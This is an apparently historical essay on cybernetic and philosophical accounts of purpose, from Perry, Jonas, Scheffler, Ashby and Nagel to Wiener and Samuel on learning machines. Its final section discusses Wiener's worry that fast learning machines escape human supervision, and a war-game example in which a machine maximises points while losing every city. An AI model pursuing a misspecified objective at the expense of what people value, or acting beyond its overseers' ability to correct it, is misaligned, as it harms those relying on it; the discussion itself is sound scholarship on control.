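Taylor began his rejoinder by praising the reply for clarifying the cyberneticians' position. He also accepted its criticism that he had attacked their idea of purpose without offering his own. He then offered one based on belief and desire, and credited the philosopher Curt Ducasse with suggesting it.

Ducasse, in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926), defended teleological explanation in psychology but wanted a sharper line between it and mechanism. On his analysis, someone acts purposively when three conditions hold:

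- the person believes that if X happens, Y will happen;
- the person desires Y;
- the belief and the desire together cause the person to do X.

The murderous driver meets all three conditions. He wants the man dead, believes that turning the wheel will help, and turns the wheel because of both. The instruments meet none of them, unless somebody can show that a circuit has beliefs and desires. On this account, two cars can move in exactly the same way even if only one is steered with a purpose.

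Taylor supported this with a remark about self-knowledge. We may have to infer other people's purposes from what they do, but we don't have to observe our own behaviour to know our own purposes. The driver knew what he wanted before he started the engine. If so, behaviour can be good evidence of a purpose without being the purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener could not easily dismiss this, because the 1943 paper had appealed to a person's awareness of voluntary action when it defended the concept of purpose. But to accept it, they would have to give up the idea that studying inputs and outputs can capture everything about purpose.

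They could have pressed Taylor on belief. He didn't want to say that people have purposes only when they are thinking about them, so he used the word "belief" very broadly. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, he wrote, even if he had never given the chair a thought. But the plainest evidence for that belief is that the man sat down. If an unconscious readiness to act can be a belief, a cybernetician will ask why a torpedo's readiness to turn towards a noise is not a belief that the noise comes from its target. Taylor needs some further difference between the man and the torpedo. He could naturally point to the man's ability to have conscious beliefs as well, but then his definition would depend on consciousness more than its wording suggests.

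### A similar thesis in 1917

Taylor also denied that the cyberneticians' idea was new. He noted that the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis more than thirty years earlier, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. This is true, but Perry did not conclude in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) that such devices have purposes. His discussion supports Rosenblueth and Wiener against some of Taylor's objections but also raises a new objection to their view.

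Perry distinguished a tendency to equilibrium from a tendency to *maintain* equilibrium. A moving body that slows down tends to a state of rest, and a clock tends to run down, but neither does anything to restore that state after a disturbance. A clock would tend to maintain a state only if it had an extra mechanism that rewound its spring whenever the tension ran out. A candle flame that bends in a gust and then recovers its shape does not maintain equilibrium either. It recovers because the gust has stopped and the original causes are operating as before, not because it counteracted the gust. A house with a furnace and a thermostat does maintain equilibrium, because it offsets the cold while the cold is still there. This distinction rules out the boulder and the stopped clock without referring to final conditions or correlations.

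He summed up these adjustments in a formula:

E + R = C

E is what the environment does, R is the system's response, and C is the outcome, which follows a constant rule. In the simplest case C is always zero, because R cancels E. In what Perry called progressive adjustment, C moves through an orderly series towards a final term, as when an animal grows to maturity despite an irregular food supply. He illustrated both cases with small sums.

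| Kind of adjustment | Environment (E) | Response (R) | Outcome (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | 1, then 2, then 3 | −1, then −2, then −3 | 0 each time |
| Progressive | 1, then 3, then 5, then 2 | 1, then 0, then −1, then 3 | 2, then 3, then 4, then 5 |

In the second row, the responses and disturbances both look haphazard, but their sums rise by one each time. Perry imagined the series continuing to 10, after which the system would hold its position by compensation. A third kind, preparatory adjustment, covers a bird that flies south before the winter can harm it. The journey as a whole offsets the winter, though no single stage cancels the cold of that day. The 1943 paper described something similar in its class of predictive behaviour.

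Perry had already taken the position on designers that Rosenblueth and Wiener later took. He wrote that, as far as the mechanisms themselves are concerned, it is "accidental" that human minds designed automatic heating plants. In his view, such a mechanism might have arisen in nature, and we should not confuse how an inventor works with how the invention works.

He nevertheless preferred to keep the word "purpose" for adjustment that is plastic, or modifiable. A thermostat responds to its reading by a fixed rule. The rule happens to keep the room's temperature steady, but the thermostat does not respond *because* of that result. Perry argued that the result would then have to determine whether the response occurs. The miswired thermostat described earlier, for example, keeps heating at 49 °C because nothing in it registers that heating no longer brings the room to the temperature on the dial.

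Rosenblueth and Wiener could insist that a fixed rule is enough to make a machine purposeful, but then they would have to explain to Perry why the room's steady temperature explains the heating. Or they could reserve "purposeful" for machines that change their own rules when the results are bad, and stop applying it to the thermostat and most torpedoes of the time. Perry did not think that logic forced the choice. He said it would not be nonsense to call the set temperature "good" for the house and an open window "bad", but he found a narrower use of the words more convenient. Taylor had therefore cited a predecessor who agreed with him about purpose but with his opponents about designers.

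### Jonas on serving a purpose and having one

In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A hammer serves a carpenter's purpose, but nobody thinks it has a purpose of its own. Jonas held that feedback makes a machine better at serving a purpose without giving it one. An automatic pilot takes over some of a person's work, but people still decide why to make the journey.

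Jonas's argument starts from need. A living thing must keep taking in matter and energy from its surroundings or it dies. Because it exists only by continuing to act, how things turn out matters to it. Animals feel this as hunger, fear and other emotions. Jonas thought that cybernetics had provided for sensing and movement but had left out the appetite that makes an animal use its senses to guide its movement. A machine, by contrast, exists whether it is running or idle. In his view, it cannot have a purpose because it has no needs and therefore no stake in the outcome.

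The torpedo takes in sound and turns its rudder, so it has something like senses and muscles. But it could sit in storage for ten years without harm. If it hits the ship, it is destroyed, and if it misses, it sinks when its power runs out. Neither outcome is better or worse for the torpedo, though it matters to the crew who fired it, the navy that bought it and the sailors on the target ship. Jonas would say that the torpedo serves the crew's purpose and has none of its own, however well it steers.

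Self-destruction alone doesn't show this, since a honeybee may die after stinging. Jonas can say that the bee still has needs, and that an animal may risk or lose its life in acting on them.

The cyberneticians had a tempting reply, which was to describe need itself as feedback. Perry had already treated hunger this way, saying that an animal searches harder when its food supply falls below normal. An engineer could build a machine that drives to a socket whenever its battery runs low. If the machine has something to lose by failing, the objection no longer seems to apply.

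Jonas would answer that a machine with a flat battery is still a machine and can be recharged next year, while an animal that starves is dead. The difference is real, but less sharp than his argument needs. Some seeds and microscopic animals can dry out, almost stop their chemistry, and revive when wet. They may not be pursuing anything while dry, but few people would class them with torpedoes. Jonas could reply that they must eventually resume metabolism or decay. An engineer could then object that machines rust too, so the contrast may be only a matter of how fast each decays.

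More fundamentally, the engineer's reply does not explain why a low reading on a battery gauge should matter to the machine, which is what Jonas wanted to know. The reading is a fact about a quantity, and adding another feedback loop only supplies another quantity. To answer him, the cyberneticians would have to explain how anything comes to matter to any system, living or not, and negative feedback was never a theory of that. Alternatively, they could stop claiming that machines have a purpose in Jonas's sense, and say that "intrinsically purposeful" means only that the machine's own mechanism keeps steering it to a target.

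This concession would require them to give up some rhetoric but change very little of their engineering. Knowing that a torpedo follows noise greatly helps a captain trying to escape it, while knowing that it has no needs doesn't help him at all. Jonas's distinction is more useful at the inquiry afterwards, because it gives investigators a reason to look beyond the torpedo when they ask who wanted the ship sunk.

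### Scheffler's missing ship

In "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959), the American philosopher of science Israel Scheffler asked whether the cyberneticians' account of purpose works for the cases they cared about most. His objections did not depend on need or consciousness.

Rózsahegyi sets out the first step as it appears in Scheffler's 1963 book *The Anatomy of Inquiry*. On the 1943 account, signals from the goal guide purposeful behaviour. The final condition cannot send signals, because it comes after the behaviour. So the goal must be something that exists during the behaviour, which Scheffler called the goal-object. This is the object in relation to which the machine is to reach its final condition. The examples in the 1950 reply suit his reading, since a sound source, a light and a rabbit can all exist throughout the chase.

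A further problem arises when the goal object does not exist. Suppose a crew fires a homing torpedo into a stretch of sea where there is no ship, and it runs on, listening, until its power gives out. Most people would say that it was seeking a target and failed to find one. But Rosenblueth and colleagues classed behaviour as non-feedback if no signals from the goal modify it along the way. This torpedo received no such signals, so its behaviour falls outside their teleological class. An identical torpedo fired towards a ship would behave teleologically, although the two differ only in what lies ahead of them. The same problem arises when people search the house for keys that have fallen down a drain.

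The cyberneticians could accept the result, since the 1943 paper says that signals are necessary "if a goal is to be attained", and the second torpedo attains no goal. But then they could no longer say that the torpedo was looking for a ship, the kind of statement they had hoped to make respectable.

A better answer defines the torpedo's purpose by what it *would* do. It would turn if a ship came within range, and a tester can confirm this by towing a noisemaker past an identical torpedo. Purpose is then a disposition, like the brittleness of a glass that nobody has dropped. Outsiders can still test for it, so the cyberneticians could avoid claims about minds and souls. But they would have to abandon the 1943 scheme's method of classifying behaviour by the signals that actually arrive.

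They could also locate the goal inside the machine. This fits the thermostat, which works from its own setting and never had a goal-object. Similarly, a memory of the keys can direct the search when the keys themselves cannot. But an investigator has to open the machine or study the brain to find a setting or a memory, and the 1943 paper had tried to define purpose without doing that.

Rózsahegyi argues that a machine's goal cannot simply be an object, even when the object exists. She notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed that one light-sensitive machine might seek the light and another avoid it. The lamp and the signals are the same in both cases, so the lamp alone cannot distinguish the machines' goals. She concludes that a goal is a relation between the machine and the object, such as being close to the lamp or far from it. This brings back Scheffler's problem, because the relation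 doesn't exist yet while the machine is moving. Her solution is that the relation exists beforehand in the mind of the designer, who built the machine to bring it about. She holds that without human purposes we cannot explain why the machine has the goal it has.

This conflates two explanations that Perry had kept separate. The designer's intention explains why the torpedo contains a circuit that turns it towards noise. The circuit explains why the torpedo just turned left, and would explain the turn equally well if the designer had wired the circuit by mistake.

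### Behaviour that fits several goals

Scheffler's other objection was that the same behaviour may fit several goals equally well. A torpedo closing on a ship is also closing on the ship's propeller, the loudest noise in the area and its own destruction, and its behaviour does not show which of these is its goal. The objection counts against any definition that identifies a goal from behaviour, including the one the British philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed in 1953.

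Testers can rule out some of the candidates. If they replace the explosive with ballast, the torpedo steers just as before, so the explosion does not guide it. A decoy noisemaker, like the one described earlier, rules out the ship and its propeller.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett later generalized this procedure in *Cognitive ethology*. If an animal has G as its goal, it reliably does whatever would soon lead to G, as long as the action is within its powers. For example, an animal whose goal is eating will kill when killing leads to eating, and climb when climbing does. Killing would be a bad guess at its goal, because the animal also climbs for food when there is nothing to kill. The right goal is the one that accounts for what the animal does in many different situations.

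Bennett's pattern eliminates many rivals, but further tests also cast doubt on Rosenblueth and Wiener's claim that the torpedo's goal was the source of the sound. Suppose the torpedo has a microphone on each side, turns towards the louder reading and runs straight when the two match. With a ship dead ahead, both read 60. A tester then fixes a small buzzer next to the left microphone, raising that reading to 65. The torpedo turns left until the ship, now off to its right, raises the right-hand reading enough to match. It holds that balance although it is no longer pointing at the ship or at the loudest noise in the sea. The torpedo was always controlling the difference between the two readings, with zero as the reference value.

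Experiments cannot rule out every rival description of a torpedo's purpose. None can separate "reach a ship" from "reach a ship or a sea serpent that sounds like one", because sea serpents don't exist. Anyone sensible picks the simpler description, but that choice comes from the investigator's standards for a good theory rather than from the torpedo's movements. The cyberneticians could accept this, because physicists also choose between theories that fit the same data. But they would have to stop suggesting that a purpose can simply be read off behaviour. They would also have to specify which quantity a machine controls, and within what limits, before describing its purpose in terms of ships.

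## The 1950s: goal-seeking defined by variables and disturbances

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, had already started from quantities and limits. He wanted to know how a brain could be a machine and still learn to behave better. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used a kitten and a fire as his standard example. A kitten that has never met a fire may sniff at it, stalk it or walk into it. An experienced cat sits at a comfortable distance, moving back when the fire flares up and closer when it burns low. Ashby wanted to describe this change without saying that the cat had acquired a purpose.

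He rejected the suggestion that behaviour is adaptive if the animal responds "correctly" to a stimulus, arguing that "correctly" could only mean whatever the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. He looked instead at what the behaviour does to the animal's own body.

### Essential variables

Ashby called quantities essential variables if they were closely tied to survival and a large change in one sooner or later brought large changes in the others. When a rat's pulse stops, for example, its breathing stops too and its body cools to room temperature. Blood pressure is an essential variable because a man will soon die if his systolic pressure drops from 120 mm of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one is trivial.

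Ashby thought that an experimenter could find an animal's essential variables without knowing in advance what matters to it. The experimenter moves one variable after another away from its usual value and observes what happens. The animal recovers from some of these changes, but after others the deviations grow until it has turned into "something very different from what it was originally". An animal survives as long as no essential variable leaves its limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the variables within those limits. For example, glucose in human blood should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When the level falls, the liver releases more glucose and appetite increases. When it rises, the liver, muscles and skin take up glucose and the kidneys excrete the excess.

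Ashby applied the same idea to machines and called it stability. The investigator marks out a region, and the system is stable there if no path that starts inside the region ever leaves it. A thermostat set at 37 °C and pushed to 40 °C might stay between 36 and 40 from then on. If one of its components is reversed, the temperature has no such limit except, as Ashby remarked, the melting point of the solder. He was content to call the behaviour of a stable system "goal-seeking". The goal is then a region within which certain quantities stay, and the description does not refer to anyone's intention.

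### One run of the homeostat

An ordinary thermostat wired in reverse stays that way until somebody rewires it. Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could change its own connections. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent a current to coils in the other three, which pushed their magnets. The current was proportional to how far the sending unit's magnet had swung from the centre. Each incoming current had one setting for its direction and another for its strength.

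Suppose all four magnets are at rest and the operator pushes one aside. Its current changes, so the other three magnets move, and their currents push back on the first. Depending on the settings, the swings either die away, returning all four magnets to the centre, or grow. When a magnet has swung about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a rotary switch in that unit moves to its next position, which changes the direction and strength of the incoming current. The switch keeps moving at regular intervals until the new settings bring the magnets back. The relay then opens and the switch stops. The machine therefore keeps the first settings that hold the magnets within their limits, even if others would work better.

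Ashby took the values on the switches from a published table of random numbers. Chance therefore entered when he built the machine, and during a run each switch just steps through its list. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which makes

25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625

combinations. The usual figure is correct as a count of switch positions, though Ashby noted that the values were not all different. It is not a count of stable arrangements.

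The traces Ashby printed come from simpler runs with one, two or three units. In the two-unit run, he reversed a connection by hand and both magnets ran past their limits. The switch moved once, and the first new setting happened to be stable. Pushing the second magnet up had previously moved the first one up, but now moved it down, which compensated for the reversal. When Ashby reversed the connection again, the switch moved three times before reaching a stable setting. In the three-unit run, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he thought of only after building the machine. The magnets ran past their limits, the switches moved, and the machine settled into an arrangement that was stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, that arrangement was no longer stable.

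Ashby called such a system ultrastable. He compared it with an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons are reversed, so that it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until the plane passed a limit. It would then change its connections until the plane levelled out, provided the plane had not already crashed. This is close to what Perry required in 1917 for attributing purpose, because the result of the machine's behaviour helps to determine whether the behaviour continues.

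A few trials were enough with one or two units, but the method may be hopelessly slow with many. As a rough illustration, if stability needed 20 connections to point the right way and each had an even chance of doing so, a random arrangement would work about once in a million trials. Ashby knew about this problem and devoted much of the book to systems whose parts can adapt separately.

### Who chose the limits

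For an animal, the limits can be explained without a designer, because the animal dies outside them. In aphorisms published by the Cybernetics Society, Ashby wrote that a species' goals are what natural selection has driven it to.

The homeostat's limit is 45 degrees because the current there grows strong enough to close the relay. A more sensitive relay would have made it 20 degrees, and a magnet that swings to 60 degrees does the machine no harm. Experiment can show which limit is built into the machine, but not that it is the right one. Only Ashby could say whether a relay that closed at 20 degrees was a fault. He also speculated about a homeostat that could move around, with limits that would lead it towards bright light. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) describes a robot of this kind. Its builder has to set those limits, and could set them so that the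 robot moves towards the dark instead.

Ashby could therefore describe goal-seeking without mentioning a designer, but he still needed the designer to explain why a machine seeks one goal rather than another. He also changed the designer's task. By his estimate, an ordinary system with a thousand main variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, whereas an ultrastable one needs about six specifications. The designer no longer decides the machine's detailed behaviour and may be surprised by it, as with the glass fibre. Ashby argued that a machine that learns from experience can show more design than its designer put in, because its environment has supplied the rest.

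Whoever controls the environment therefore has some control over the machine. Ashby described an experiment in which the psychologist O. H. Mowrer put rats on an electrified floor with a pedal that stopped the shocks. The rats jumped, squealed and bit the floor until they happened to press the pedal, and after about ten trials they usually went straight to it. Nobody had given the rat the goal of pressing the pedal, but Mowrer had set up the experiment so that pressing it kept the rat within its own limits.

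### Directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff wanted to explain how "blind, stupid, and by inclination chaotic, atoms" come to produce purpose-like activity. His answer was a relation he called directive correlation, which holds between a response and the circumstances it has to suit. Ashby copied the quoted words into his journal in January 1952, in an entry preserved in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive.

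For example, the house in the first section loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than outdoors, so only some combinations of weather and heater power give a room temperature of 20 °C.

| Outdoor temperature | Room with heater at 1,100 W | Room with heater at 2,200 W |
|---|---|---|
| 9 °C | 20 °C | 31 °C |
| −2 °C | 9 °C | 20 °C |

A thermostat with an integral term produces the two good combinations and, once it has settled, avoids the two bad ones. It does so because a single earlier event, the change in the weather, affects both sides. Colder air makes the house lose more heat and also, by way of the sensor, makes the heater give more. Sommerhoff called the common cause the coenetic variable and the outcome the focal condition. In his account, a response is directively correlated with a circumstance, with respect to an outcome, when:

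- an earlier variable affects both the response and the circumstance;
- over a range of values that this variable could have taken, the response and circumstance would have come in pairs that produce the outcome;
- mismatched pairs would not have produced it.

This definition covers some cases that were difficult for the 1943 classification. A snake's strike is too fast for feedback, but the frog's position beforehand determines both where the snake strikes and where the frog is a moment later. If the frog had been further left, the snake would have struck further left. A soldier aiming a gun at a lamp also counts as goal-seeking, because the soldier would have aimed elsewhere if the lamp had been moved beforehand. The gun alone does not count, since nothing connects the lamp's position to the barrel once the soldier has gone.

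Conant and Ashby later described Sommerhoff's scheme as perhaps the most general account of regulation, and illustrated it with an airport. The control tower responds to each aircraft's position and remaining fuel in order to keep outcomes within a set of "good" ones. Conant and Ashby's theory takes that set as given, so it can be used to show that a control tower prevents collisions or that a saboteur in the tower reliably causes them, depending on which outcomes someone has specified as good.

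### Nagel's conditions

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, built on Sommerhoff and Wiener in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He wanted to show that biologists who explain things by goals need no special kind of explanation that physicists lack. Simplified a little, his account makes a system goal-directed with respect to a property G when it meets four conditions:

1. Variables such as A, B and C describe the parts or processes on which G depends, and certain combinations of their values are enough to produce G.
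2. The variables are independent, in that any value of one at a given moment could, within limits, occur together with any value of the others at that moment.
3. If A changed by a certain amount and nothing else did, the system would lose G.
4. When A does change by that amount, B or C changes as well, in such a way that the system keeps G or returns to it.

Nagel allowed the initial change to come from outside the system. In his 1977 lectures, he described goal-seeking behaviour as plastic, because it can reach the goal by different routes, and persistent, because it adjusts when something would otherwise prevent it from reaching the goal. His example was the water content of blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that change with the concentration.

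| System | Property G | What changes | What compensates | Could they have varied independently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with an integral term | Room at 20 °C | Outdoor temperature | Heater power | Yes: with the wire to the heater cut, any power can go with any weather |
| Homing torpedo | Equal sound at both microphones | Direction of the noise | Rudder angle | Yes: with the rudder disconnected, any angle can go with any direction |
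| Pendulum | Bob at rest at its lowest point | Angle of the bob after a push | Pull back towards the bottom | No: the angle fixes the pull |

The thermostat meets the conditions only when its heater is powerful enough for the weather. The faulty thermostat on the windowsill meets them for the sill's temperature but not for the room's, which is the correct diagnosis of the fault.

### The pendulum

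Without the second condition, the pendulum would count as goal-directed, because it comes to rest at the same point from either side and returns there after every gust of wind. A marble in a bowl does the same. Nagel conceded that persistence and plasticity occur in almost every process that restores an equilibrium, and that a concept of goal-directedness that applied to all of these processes would be superfluous.

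Perry's distinction between maintaining an equilibrium and merely returning to one does little to distinguish a thermostat from a pendulum. In a steady wind, a pendulum hangs at an angle where gravity balances the wind. When the weather turns cold, a thermostat without an integral term lets the room settle a little further from 20 °C. Both partly offset a disturbance while it continues.

Nagel replied that the pendulum's variables are not independent. A one-kilogram bob held 10 degrees from the vertical experiences a pull of about 1.7 newtons towards the bottom, and at 20 degrees about 3.4. The pull at 10 degrees cannot be 3.4 newtons unless the bob's mass or the strength of gravity changes. A heater, by contrast, can run at full power on a warm day or stay off in a frost unless a thermostat controls it.

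In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau argues that no version of this reply works. If Nagel only requires that two independent variables affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies as goal-directed, because its length changes with the temperature. If he requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a magnet under its steel bob qualifies. A stricter version, requiring the disturbance and the correction to be independent of each other, would exclude the pendulum but also the thermostat, which is designed to make the correction depend on the disturbance.

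Nagel answered this last difficulty using the example of Watt's governor. Once an engineer disconnects the governor from the engine, its arms can hang at any spread, regardless of the engine's speed. The spread therefore depends on the speed only because of how the parts are assembled. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, since smashing the bowl also ends the balance between disturbance and correction.

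Nagel could answer that the two cases are not quite alike. An unhitched governor still has arms that can move to different positions, and an engineer can compare these with the engine's speed. When the marble's bowl is broken, no corrective part is left. But a potter could remake the bowl with a different slope at any point, and Nagel would have to explain why that doesn't show that slope and position are independent. His condition identifies clear cases, in which a separable part such as a heater or rudder makes the correction, but it doesn't give a sharp boundary.

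Bedau argues that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. If an animal used such a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's movements would be part of a goal-directed system, although the physics had not changed. This account fits the ordinary use of "goal", but it brings back the question of whose good is at stake, which cybernetics had set aside. It also makes the term less useful for diagnosing faults. The thermostat on the windowsill benefits nobody by overheating the house, but an engineer still needs to know that it is holding the sill at 20 °C and will counteract attempts to change that temperature.

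Others have accepted a broad concept of goal-seeking. Ashby's definition of stability includes even a cube resting on a table, and Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, observed that a mathematician's definition of feedback would apply to the relation between position and momentum in an ordinary pendulum. The philosopher Matthew Tugby counts thermostats as arguably goal-directed and thinks the Earth's water and rock cycles might be too. In a passage quoted by Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Nagel pointed out that people once thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, and left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis.

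### Missing goals and several goals

These definitions partly answer Scheffler's objection about the torpedo with no ship to chase. Ashby's limits belong to the system, so they exist whether or not anything exists that would satisfy them. An antelope whose blood is short of water searches the veldt for a river even if every river is dry. Ashby also retold an observation by the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, whose ducklings were used to bathing in a tin every morning. When Morgan gave them the tin without water, they went through the motions of washing for about ten minutes. The next day they soon gave up, and on the third morning they walked up to the dry tin and left, so the missing water did change their behaviour over the three days.

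Sommerhoff's and Nagel's definitions refer to what would happen over a range of conditions. A torpedo in an empty sea can therefore count as goal-seeking because of how it would respond to a ship, but only if whoever applies the definition includes ships in the range. The definitions fail, however, when the goal is impossible under any conditions. A man who spends his life trying to build a perpetual-motion machine has a goal, though nothing he does could achieve it.

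A system with several goals at once is easier to handle under Ashby's definition of adaptive behaviour. An animal has many essential variables, and the homeostat had four main ones, each with its own limits. But the definition includes no way to rank them. For example, sweating cools the body but uses up water, and when an animal can't keep both its temperature and its water within limits, the definition doesn't determine which it should sacrifice.

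Scheffler's other worry, that one piece of behaviour may fit several goals, remains in a milder form. Nagel's conditions apply only after somebody has named a property G, and a system may meet them for many properties at once. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 °C also holds the mercury in a wall thermometer at a certain height. Carrying the thermometer outdoors distinguishes the two properties, because the mercury drops and the heater does not respond.

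### A test by disturbance

An engineer who inherits a controller with no manual can use these definitions to work out what it controls. The engineer picks a quantity that the controller may be holding steady and calculates how far a known disturbance would move it if nothing compensated. If the quantity moves much less than that, something is compensating. If it moves the opposite way, as the room temperature did with the sensor on the windowsill, the controller is active but controlling something else, and the engineer should try another quantity. Larger disturbances then show where the control fails. Finally, cutting the link to the heater shows whether that link was responsible for the compensation.

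The loop has to stay closed until that last step. Ashby noted that most physiological experiments deliberately break it. In Pavlov's experiments, for instance, the dog's salivation had no effect on the bell or any other stimulus. Breaking the loop is a good way to study a single response, but not to find out what the response keeps steady when the animal is free.

The engineer should also pay more attention to what an ultrastable machine holds steady than to how it responds. After one reset, the homeostat's first magnet moved down where it had moved up before, though the limits had not changed. A tester who recorded only the direction of movement would have concluded that the machine now had the opposite goal. Small pushes would not have revealed the resetting, because the switches move only when a magnet passes its limit.

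Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, later questioned how much anyone can learn about a system's goals from outside. Where the test applies, however, it works equally well when the designers are unavailable or dishonest, and it can reveal a goal that none of them intended.

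## 1959–1964: Wiener and Samuel on whose purposes a learning machine carries out

Ashby's homeostat changed its own connections by stepping through a list of random settings. By 1959 Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist at IBM, had written a checkers program that improved more systematically and, with practice, learned to beat him. Wiener thought this showed how people could lose control of learning machines. Samuel disagreed, arguing that the program was only following instructions he had written.

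### The checkers program

Nobody can follow every possible line of play in checkers to the end of the game. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, Samuel's program looked as many moves ahead as it could and chose its move from there. It needed a way to tell promising positions from poor ones, so Samuel gave it a scoring formula.

Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), explains this kind of scoring with three factors: how many squares a player commands, how freely the player's pieces can move, and how many pieces the player has. The program multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results:

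score = a × command + b × mobility + c × pieces

Wiener gives 10, 3 and 2 as one possible set of weights, and 9, 4 and 4 as another. Suppose move A would put the program three squares ahead of its opponent and level in other respects, while move B would put it two squares, one available move and two pieces ahead.

| Weights for command, mobility and pieces | Score of move A | Score of move B |
|---|---|---|
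| 10, 3, 2 | 30 | 27 |
| 9, 4, 4 | 27 | 30 |

With the first set of weights, the program plays A, giving up two pieces and some mobility for one square. If the weights never changed, an opponent who discovered this habit could exploit it in every game. Wiener compares such a program to a chess player with a rigid personality, who falls for the same trick again and again.

Samuel's program could change its weights. In Wiener's description, a learning machine of this kind keeps a record of past games and reviews them to score the weightings instead of the moves. A weighting does well if it gives high scores to positions that occur mainly in winning games. A program that kept losing after moves like A would therefore shift towards weights that favour B, and the old trick would stop working. Samuel's program also stored positions it had met and got much of its practice by playing against itself.

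In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that after 8 or 10 hours of play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. He gave the program the rules, a "sense of direction", and a list of factors that might have something to do with winning. He didn't specify how much each factor mattered, or whether having more of it was good or bad.

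Samuel was not an expert at checkers. Wiener says that the machine beat him fairly consistently for a long time, but that with some more instruction and practice Samuel could beat it again. In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM's publicity described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reports that Nealey called himself a master, but that his tournament results didn't support the claim and he won the Connecticut title only in 1966. In his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel conceded that the program still couldn't outplay masters.

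### Wiener's argument

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and appeared in *Science* the following May. In it, he attacked the popular reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in. Many people took this to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

Wiener began with checkers-playing machines. The programmer fixes the list of factors that such a machine can use, but not the weights it ends up with or the tactics that follow from them. People who had played against these machines said the machines showed originality. As a result, Wiener argued, the designer and the operator lose an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

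Wiener accepted that people can, in principle, eventually understand any machine they make, but he worried that they would understand it too late. Machines work much faster than people do, so people may not be able to explain what a machine did until long after it has finished. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly will hit the wall, even if they can explain the accident afterwards.

Wiener argued that even if somebody can always switch the machine off, the switch is no use to people who don't know that they need to use it. He returned to the patients who have lost their sense of limb position. Their muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but they can't stand up because they can't sense that they are starting to fall. Supervising a machine also depends on feedback, and it can fail as easily from lack of information as from lack of power to intervene.

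Wiener's example of this was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 2,000 more bottles a day than it can sell. The owner will have 14,000 spare bottles if he notices after a week, and 360,000 if he notices after 180 days. In both cases the instruction is equally bad and the owner can stop the machines, so the difference in damage comes entirely from the delay.

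Wiener concluded that if we use a machine that we can't effectively interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The condition matters because people who can interfere don't need an exact specification. Someone filling a bath can watch the water and turn off the tap. In *God and Golem* Wiener says that people usually get what they want by comparing the results so far with what they expected, and turning back if necessary. The danger is much greater when a machine contains the whole feedback loop and nobody can inspect it until the end. He wrote that he would have hated to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

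### The broom and the war game

The story of the sorcerer's apprentice illustrates both halves of the argument. In Goethe's poem, a sorcerer leaves his apprentice to fill a water butt. The boy uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom fetch the water. The broom does this very efficiently and keeps going when the butt overflows, because the boy has forgotten the words that stop it. The house is flooding when the sorcerer comes home and says them.

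The boy wanted a full water butt, but he told the broom to fetch water, which served his purpose only until the butt was full. In the terms of the earlier sections, the broom has no reference value for the water level and no means of sensing it. Wiener adds that the boy might have drowned even if the right spell had been in the sorcerer's library, because he would have had to find it while the water was rising.

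Wiener took the war game more seriously, because he thought armies would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A checkers program can learn from thousands of real games, but a program for nuclear war can't learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. The weapons would also change before anyone had gathered enough experience. So the machine would have to train on a war game, and someone would have to write the rules for winning it.

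Suppose the rules award 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and deduct 5 for each base lost. One plan destroys 90 enemy bases and loses 60, which scores

(90 × 10) − (60 × 5) = 600

Another plan avoids the war and scores zero. The first plan still scores 600 even if the country loses all its cities, because the rules don't mention cities. A machine trained on this game would learn to fight. Wiener called such a result a "nominal victory on points", won by sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

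Whoever wrote the rules could easily add cities once somebody had thought of them, but would also have to say how many points a city is worth and what to do about famine, disease and whatever else nobody has experienced. Wiener pointed out that there were no experts in atomic war, because nobody had fought one in which both sides used atomic weapons. He had faced a much milder version of the problem in 1942, when he built his predictor to minimise mean-square error although he wanted it to hit planes. He could see from the records of two flights how far those two aims diverged.

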